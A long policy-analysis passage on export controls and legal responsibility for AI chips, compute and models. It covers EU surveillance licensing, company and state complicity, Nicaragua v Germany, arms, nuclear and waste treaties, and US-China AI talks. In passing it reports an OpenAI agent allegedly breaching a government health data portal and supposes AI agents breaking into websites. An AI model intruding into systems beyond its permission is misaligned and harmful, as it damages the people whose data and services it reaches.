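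An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority informs the exporter that the item may be intended, even partly, for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intention through its own due diligence must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. A member state may also require a licence when an exporter has grounds to suspect such an intention.

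The European Commission published guidelines on these duties in October 2024. They advise an exporter to:

- check whether the product could count as a cyber-surveillance item;
- consider how somebody could misuse its functions;
- look into the buyer, the final user and any resellers, including their record on human rights;
- plan how to prevent misuse.

According to the guidelines, awareness means positive knowledge, so the possibility of misuse is not enough, but the exporter must still take steps to find out. This rule is softer than the American one on remote access to chips, which can treat a data centre's refusal to identify its tenants as knowledge. An exporter in Europe that asks a few questions and gets vague answers may honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

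The definition covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, which plainly excludes general-purpose chips and almost certainly excludes ordinary cloud storage. The Dutch authorities could not have used Article 5 to stop Unit 8200 from renting space on Azure. Under the guidelines, face-recognition software that analyses stored video can qualify, but only if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. The Commission says that surveillance with street cameras everyone can see may still be covert when people do not know what else the authorities do with the pictures.

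In 2020, Amnesty cited a case of this kind to criticise the EU's earlier export rules. The French company Morpho won a contract in 2015 to supply face-recognition equipment to Shanghai's police, and no EU rule required it to get a licence. Today Morpho would at least have to consider whether Article 5 applied.

Data on surveillance licences are thin, and the best-known figures are older than Article 5. In 2017 a group of European journalists obtained figures from 17 EU countries, which had approved 317 applications to export surveillance technology since 2014 and refused 14. The refusal rate was

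14 ÷ (317 + 14) ≈ 4.2%

This looks permissive, particularly as nearly a third of the approvals were for countries that the American organisation Freedom House rates as "not free". But companies may not apply for sales that they expect an authority to refuse, in which case the rate understates how much the rules deter.

The 2021 regulation requires the Commission to publish yearly data on licence applications for cyber-surveillance exports, by product and destination, and on the decisions. This is an improvement, but the reports come out about two years late and don't name the exporter or the final user. Licensing statistics also can't count the exports that most worry critics of Article 5, those where a company concluded that it had nothing to notify. An authority could find these exports by inspecting the due-diligence files of companies that have never notified it.

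### Would makers of general tools answer for everything?

If supplying satellite phones can make someone an accomplice, a company that sells spreadsheet software to a prison service might well worry about its own liability. Cory Andrews, general counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation, says in *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2025) that liability requires "more than the routine sale of a legal product". If companies feared liability for routine sales, they might stop selling to any country with an abusive police force, and its schools and hospitals would lose the same technology.

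Andrews is right about routine sales, and few people who want companies held responsible disagree. The dispute is over which sales are routine. A sale stops being routine when the seller tailors the product to the abuse, keeps serving the abuser, or has specific notice of the abuse.

Few companies could object to being held responsible for tailoring a product to a customer's abusive use, since an engineer who trains software to recognise Uyghur faces knows what it is for. But this responsibility has a limit, because AI customers can increasingly do the tailoring themselves. A police force can buy an ordinary face-search system and train it on labelled photographs of a minority, with much the same result, and the maker may never find out.

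Continuing service matters because an exporter may learn of abuses only after the sale. A company that sold a system innocently in 2024 does not become an accomplice to earlier abuses when it learns of them in 2026. But each update it sends after that is new assistance, given knowingly. This is why the alleged years of support from San Jose made the case against Cisco much stronger than a single delivery would have.

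Notice is the most contentious of the three because anyone can send a complaint. Some complaints will be false, and a government's opponents have obvious reasons to accuse its suppliers. A complaint should therefore oblige a company to investigate, not to cut the customer off. Suppose a large cloud company receives 200 serious complaints a year and spends $100,000 investigating each. The total of $20 million is about 0.007% of Microsoft's revenue of roughly $282 billion in the year to June 2025. For a hosting company with revenue of $5 million, three such investigations would cost 6% of its revenue. The smaller company could reasonably do less, for example by putting the complaint to the customer and recording the answer.

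The history of the Alien Tort Statute gives little support to the fear of endless lawsuits. A study that Justice Sotomayor cites in the U.S. Supreme Court case counted just 300 suits under the statute by 2022, of which 52 succeeded. That is a small number for a law more than two centuries old, even if most of the suits came after 1980. The counts don't capture the law's full effect on companies, since some will have settled to avoid publicity and others may have turned down sales that would have harmed nobody.

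The three conditions also help with difficult cases. Suppose a human rights group writes to the chip designer in the Malaysian case, names the tenant and the security agency, and encloses court records of 40 people the agency has held for a year because of their religion. The operator then orders another 2,000 chips. The designer now has notice, so it cannot rely on Kagan's point about unnamed dealers. If the new chips are for other tenants, they will have no effect on the detentions, and shipping them would not make the designer an accomplice. Under the Guiding Principles, it should still press the operator to deal with the named tenant. If that tenant needs the chips to retrain its model every month on new faces, the effect could be substantial. The designer therefore has to find out what the chips are for before shipping them.

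## How treaties divide duties between exporting and importing states

A government that licensed those 2,000 extra chips might be an accomplice too. International law has a separate rule for states. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set it out in Article 16 of its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state that aids or assists another state's wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the assisting state committed it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, accepted in 2007 that the rule reflects customary law, so it binds states even if they have not signed a treaty containing it.

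The article mentions only knowledge, but under the Commission's commentary the helper must also intend the wrongful act to happen, as the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* points out. On a strict reading of the commentary, the United States might not be responsible if the official who approved the chips had read every page of the letter about the 40 detainees but cared only about export revenue. The help need not be essential, as long as it contributes significantly. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), a proposal by legal scholars, would also hold a state responsible for what it "should have known", so the United States might be responsible even if the official never opened the letter.

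Because the act must also be wrongful for the helper, a state that accepts fewer human rights treaties is less likely to be responsible as an accomplice. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids arbitrary detention, and Malaysia has not. If the security agency belongs to a state that has also ratified the covenant, a detention that breaks only the covenant could implicate the United States but not Malaysia. Holding people for a year because of their religion probably also breaks customary law, which binds every state, so the difference matters mainly in less extreme cases.

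The ICJ also held in 2007 that complicity requires positive action. Granting a licence is positive action, but the US government did nothing comparable when Meta published the Llama weights that Chinese military researchers later used. A state can therefore reduce its legal exposure under Article 16 by not regulating a trade at all, a result the Commission probably did not intend. The article also covers only help to another state. Just Security examines whether the same rule applies to a state's help to armed groups. That question is still open, and it would also arise if a rebel army used an exported model.

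Arguments about Article 16 have mostly concerned military and intelligence help. Moynihan (2016) mentions states that let the forces invading Iraq cross their airspace in 2003, and states accused of assisting American drone strikes. Nobody appears to have tested the rule on chip exports.

States also have a general duty to take care that activities on their territory do not seriously harm other countries. In 1941 arbitrators held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that had damaged farms across the border in Washington state. The International Law Commission's 2001 text on preventing such harm covers only activities that risk causing it through their "physical consequences". An exported chip does not cause such harm by itself, since any harm comes from what people in another country do with it. The duty comes closer to covering a model that runs in one country and acts in another. According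 to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A data leak is not obviously a physical consequence, but the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against other states' rights, a principle that is not limited to physical consequences.

### What a court needs: Nicaragua v Germany

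The best current test of an exporting state's responsibility is the case Nicaragua brought against Germany at the International Court of Justice in March 2024 over German military exports to Israel. Nicaragua accused Germany of failing to prevent genocide in Gaza and of aiding breaches of the laws of war, and asked the Court to order an immediate halt to the exports. Israel rejects the genocide allegations as politically motivated.

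In the International Court of Justice's *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024), fifteen of the sixteen judges declined to order anything "at present". The Court gave no single reason, but most of the facts it listed favoured Germany. At least two German ministries consider each licence, and the government checks for a clear risk that the item will be used in grave crimes. The value of new licences fell from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Germany stated that 98% of the licences since 7 October 2023 were for equipment such as helmets and communications gear, rather than "war weapons".

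But the Court refused to drop the case and reminded all states of their duties when they supply arms to a party to a conflict. It also repeated a standard that is easier to meet than Article 16's. A state that is aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious risk of genocide must use all means reasonably available to prevent it.

Germany objected to the Court's jurisdiction in October 2025, three months after Nicaragua filed its full written case, according to GPIL's *Nicaragua v. Germany*. The judges heard both sides on the objection in September 2026. Germany argued that they could not rule on its conduct without first deciding whether Israel, which is not a party to the case, had acted unlawfully. Nicaragua replied that it wanted a ruling only against Germany, and that other bodies had already documented Israel's conduct, according to Mesazhi's *Nikaragua*. The Straits Times'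 *Nicaragua maintains German arms exports to Israel violate international law* reported that a ruling on jurisdiction was likely before the end of 2026 and that a final judgment was years away.

Germany's objection rests on a principle from 1954, when the ICJ refused to decide who owned looted gold because doing so would have meant judging Albania in its absence. This may be the most important issue in the case for AI, because nearly every claim against an exporting state concerns what somebody else did with the export. If the Court agrees with Germany, a victim's government will often need the consent of the main wrongdoer before it can pursue the supplier. Nicaragua's reply works where UN bodies have investigated a war for years, but few of those bodies will have investigated one police department's use of a face-search system.

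The defendant must also have accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Germany and Nicaragua had made general declarations accepting it. The United States withdrew its declaration in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels there, and China has none. Other states can therefore usually sue these two countries, the leading exporters of AI, in the Court only under a treaty that gives it jurisdiction.

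The German government publishes figures on the military exports it approves, so Nicaragua's lawyers could tell the Court that Germany had approved more than €1.5 billion of them to Israel since October 2023, nearly half of it between April and June 2026. US law, by contrast, generally keeps individual export licences confidential. Germany also told the Court that it had issued no licences for final arms exports to Israel from 8 August to 12 September 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *Germany tells ICJ it blocked arms exports to Israel for weeks*. This helps Germany show that it took care, but makes it harder for Germany to claim that it saw no risk.

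### Four ways to divide the duties

Treaties on particular goods are more practical, because they give each side tasks to do before anything goes wrong.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 relies mainly on the exporting state, which must refuse a sale if it knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, it must assess whether the weapons could be used for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, and refuse if an "overriding" risk remains after considering precautions. The importing state must provide relevant information on request, such as a statement of who will use the weapons. Every party involved in a transfer must act to prevent diversion, and any party that detects diversion must take appropriate measures, which can include warning the other states affected.

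Several overlapping instruments govern nuclear trade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its parties to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply, meaning that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks and inspects the material. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed on stricter guidelines, which are not legally binding. Under these guidelines, a buyer should normally accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, promise not to build a bomb, and get the supplier's consent before passing on the most sensitive items.

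The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on hazardous chemicals and pesticides, aims to promote "shared responsibility" between exporters and importers. Each importing state decides whether to accept a listed chemical, refuse it, or accept it on conditions. Exporting states must then make their companies respect that decision. A state that refuses a chemical must also ban its production for domestic use, so it can't use the convention to protect a local manufacturer. If an exporting state has banned or severely restricted a chemical that isn't yet listed, it must notify the importing state before the first shipment each year.

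The Basel Convention of 1989 prohibits the export of hazardous waste until the importing state has consented in writing and there is a contract for safe disposal. If a shipment is illegal through the exporter's fault, the exporting state must, within 30 days, ensure that the exporter takes the waste back or take it back itself. If the importer is at fault, the importing state must ensure that the waste is disposed of safely. If nobody can establish who was at fault, the states concerned must cooperate to deal with the waste.

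In practice, taking waste back can be slow. In 2013 and 2014 a Canadian company sent the Philippines 103 containers labelled as plastic for recycling, and inspectors found household rubbish in them, including used nappies. Canada argued for years that it had no power to make the company act. It brought 69 containers home in 2019, at public expense, after the Philippines had recalled its ambassador.

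| | Arms Trade Treaty | Nuclear supply rules | Rotterdam Convention | Basel Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The exporting state, after assessing the risk | The supplier, on conditions that the buyer must accept | The importing state, for each listed chemical | Both states, and any state the waste passes through |
| Who inspects? | Nobody under the treaty itself | The IAEA | National authorities | National authorities |
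| What information must travel? | End-user details on request, and yearly reports | Accounts of nuclear material, and the buyer's promises | Warnings about hazards, labels and safety sheets | Notice before shipment, papers with the waste, and proof of disposal |
| What happens after a breach? | The states investigate and warn each other | The IAEA can report the buyer to the UN Security Council, and suppliers can stop deliveries | A committee advises the state and can voice concern | The party at fault, or its state, must take the waste back or dispose of it |
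| Who pays? | The treaty has no rule | IAEA members fund inspections, and the plant's operator pays for accidents under separate treaties | The convention has no rule on compensation | The exporter or its state pays for the return if the exporter was at fault |

Only the nuclear rules have a working international system for paying injured people, and it makes the importer's side responsible. The Basel parties agreed a liability protocol in 1999, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect. Under the main nuclear liability treaties, the operator of a plant pays for an accident without any proof of fault, up to a limit, and must carry insurance. The company that supplied the reactor normally pays nothing. This rule made the trade possible, since few suppliers would have risked ruin over a foreign plant they didn't run, and it means victims at least know whom to sue. The same rule is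 less attractive for AI because it would relieve a careless designer of almost all responsibility.

China is a party to all four treaties, but the United States is a party only to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It signed the other three but never ratified them, and told the UN in 2019 that it did not intend to ratify the Arms Trade Treaty.

### Which duties would work for AI

The table shows how each system's main mechanism would apply to four forms of AI export. The supplier's consent to resale has its own row.

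| Duty | Chips | Rented computing power | Closed models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk before export | Yes | Yes, and again later | Yes, and again later | Only once, before release |
| Allow inspection | Yes | Yes for the machines, much harder for their use | Only where the servers are | No |
| Get the supplier's consent before passing it on | Yes | Yes, for subletting | Yes, for resold access | No |
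| Get the importing state's informed consent | Yes | Only if the provider notifies that state | Only if the developer notifies that state | No practical way to enforce it |
| Take it back | Yes, if the police can find it | Yes, by ending the service | Yes, by ending the service | No |

Risk assessment transfers most easily because it needs only an official and some information about the buyer. The Arms Trade Treaty also encourages an exporting state to reconsider a licence when it learns something new. This is of limited use once a tank has arrived, but very useful for computing power, because the provider has to keep supplying it. A treaty would first have to settle which state is the exporter. In the Malaysian case, the United States exports chips to Malaysia, which exports computing power to the tenant, wherever the tenant's engineers are. If Malaysia were the exporting state for the rental,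 it would have to assess what the tenant was going to do, a judgment the US currently claims for itself.

Inspection suits data centres fairly well, and nuclear practice suggests how often inspectors should come. The IAEA tries to detect a loss before anybody could have turned the material into a bomb, which for separated plutonium means within about a month. The equivalent for chips is the time that a diverted cluster would need to train a worrying model. If the model took as much computing as DeepSeek's V3, about 2.8 million chip-hours, 5,000 diverted chips would need

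2,800,000 ÷ 5,000 = 560 hours ≈ 23 days

and 1,000 chips would need about 117 days. A visit every three months would therefore catch the smaller theft in time but not the larger one, so inspectors should visit big data centres more often. (The most capable models take far longer to train.) Plutonium also stays dangerous for thousands of years, while a chip is obsolete in less than ten, so a treaty could let the duties on old chips expire.

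Checking that exported chips are where they should be doesn't show what they are computing, so it reassures an inspector less than the same check on plutonium. According to CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls*, some US export licences for machine tools, which cut metal parts, required the user to send the US government printed records of what the machine was doing. A data centre could keep similar records of large computing jobs. But officials told CSIS that licensing agencies had neither the staff nor the technical skill to analyse such data in volume, and most people interviewed thought the manufacturer should analyse it and report anything odd. For rented computing power, the operator would have to do this, and the checks would work only if the operator were honest.

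For a closed model, the servers to inspect are often in the exporting country. An importer such as Malaysia might want to know how an American developer responds to reports of abuse, but it would need US permission to send inspectors. It could more realistically rely on an independent auditor that both governments accept.

Requiring the supplier's consent to resale also works well for chips, since each chip has a serial number and can be in only one place. Tenants can promise not to sublet computing power, and customers can promise not to resell access to a model. The rule starts to fail when someone trains a new model on an old one's outputs, because the supplier would not recognise anything in the new model as its own. It fails completely for open weights, since their maker has already allowed everyone to pass them on.

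Informed consent looks promising for closed models because giving notice takes so little effort. A developer could write once a year to each of about 190 governments to describe its model's known dangers and list any uses that its own country forbids. A small health ministry would not have to find out for itself that a system had never been tested on its population. But an agreed list of dangerous models would never be up to date. The Rotterdam Convention gives a state nine months to respond after it receives guidance on a newly listed chemical, and by then many developers would have replaced their model. Listing also requires consensus, and a handful of governments have blocked the listing of chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, since 2006.

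The duty to take back a shipment changes most when the goods are AI. The Philippines wanted to be rid of the rubbish, so no one there resisted its return once Canada agreed to take it. Someone holding 1,000 diverted chips, however, will hide them. The importing state would have to seize the chips before the exporter could collect them, and the models trained on them would remain. A provider can end a computing contract or close an account much more quickly than it can recover chips, but nobody can take back weights that are already public.

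Basel also bars the states that generate waste from passing their duty to require safe treatment on to the importing state, a rule that would help with all four. Applied to AI, it would mean that America still had to check the tenant after Malaysia signed a promise, and that Malaysia still had to carry out its own checks even if America had done so.

### What covers AI today

None of the four regimes covers AI as such. The Arms Trade Treaty covers combat aircraft, so it might apply to an armed drone that uses AI to choose its route, but not to an AI model exported separately.

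The closest existing body is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 governments founded in 1996 and which now has 42 members. Members agree on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, and each applies the lists through its own licensing law. The lists include some high-performance computers and, since 2013, certain tools for hacking and for monitoring internet traffic, but not model weights. Members also tell each other about some of the sales they refuse, and about sales they approve after another member has refused an essentially identical one.

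Wassenaar's members, including Russia, decide by consensus. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the other members have found it very difficult to get new controls agreed. Even without this problem, the arrangement would leave out much of the chip trade, because China, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates are not members. Under its stricter Cold War predecessor, the US and its allies needed one another's permission to export sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc, and they agreed fairly well about the purpose. Today's allies agree less about China, which is a major customer of most of them.

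Governments have worked around Wassenaar by adopting similar controls at the same time. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands began to require licences for advanced chip-making equipment. In September 2024 the US dropped its own licence requirement for some such equipment when the exporting country has an equivalent control. In 2025 the EU added items to its list that Wassenaar members had been unable to agree on, and Taiwan began to require permission for exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. These measures mostly cover machines and parts for making chips. For finished AI chips, the US still relies mainly on its own rules, which it applies worldwide.

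The United Nations has broader membership but no power over exports. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its members agreed to create a scientific panel to supply evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss policy. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks the UN could at least broker agreements on cross-border uses of AI in areas such as health and warfare. He also finds that existing standards, resolutions and regional laws all have limited scope, exclude some countries, or lack a means of enforcement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but the convention sets no rules for exports.

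### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have begun to discuss AI. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue", according to the statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Officials had already held a first exchange on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

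Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this or what counts as a major operation. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

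The meeting did not soften American export policy. The Commerce Department had announced its restrictions on remote access to chips three days earlier, and Bessent defended them on his return. The title of a Euronews article published on the day of the meeting, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), fairly describes how far apart the two leaders were.

The incident channel is the part most like a treaty duty, since it would pass information between the two governments. What would trigger a message is not yet clear. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold. Kyle Chan, of the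 Brookings Institution, expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow.

Even a channel that worked perfectly would not cover most of the harms that worry importing countries. If an American model wrongly assesses patients in Manila, or a Chinese camera system helps to imprison a minority in another country, neither the American nor the Chinese government would have to report it to anyone.

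### For and against a common regime

Shared export rules would largely remove the seller's excuse that someone else will make the sale. If one state refuses to export 100,000 chips and a rival in another country replaces 40% of them, the refusal keeps out only 60,000. If both states apply the same rule and the rival refuses too, all 100,000 are kept out. The nuclear suppliers try to prevent such replacement by consulting one another before any of them approves a sale that another has refused. A rule that binds only American sellers will achieve less as Chinese chips become easier to buy.

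Importers could also benefit from a treaty. The Malaysian operator has to satisfy American officials without breaking Chinese law, and it had no say in either country's rules. Under a treaty, it might fill in one form and undergo one inspection, and its own government might take part in changing the rules. A treaty could also include a duty to the people whom AI harms, which neither country's export controls include.

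The main objection to such a regime is that the states able to write it already have the chips. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) examines subsidies, data rules and chip export controls, and finds that such policies appear to help the countries with the largest and most established technology firms. They may also break trade rules against discrimination, although trade agreements allow exceptions for national security. Aaronson warns that her cases are selective, so they can't show how common the problem is. But it is easy to see how such duties could favour large firms. If every exporter had to employ 50 people to check customers and keep records, Nvidia could easily absorb the expense, while a new chip company in India might never make its first foreign sale.

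Nuclear history gives the objection more weight. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. A few years later, a small group of suppliers began agreeing among themselves on stricter export conditions, and developing countries have complained ever since. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. A group of chip suppliers could just as easily make exceptions for countries its members favor.

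Defenders can reply that the entrenchment has already happened. Washington now decides alone which countries need licences and which companies are exempt, and it can change those decisions in a week. Almost any treaty would give Malaysia more influence than it has now. This is a persuasive reason to have a treaty, but it doesn't show that the treaty should be a suppliers' club. Importing states would be much safer under rules they had helped to write, with a fixed time for each decision, written reasons for each refusal, and something like Rotterdam's requirement that a state apply the same standard to its own producers. Such a treaty would take longer to negotiate and would probably contain weaker controls.

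The United States has the least reason to agree to a treaty while it can set the terms by itself. It would have more reason once buyers could get chips nearly as good from Huawei. But by then China would be selling to the same countries and would have more to lose from accepting limits on its own exports.
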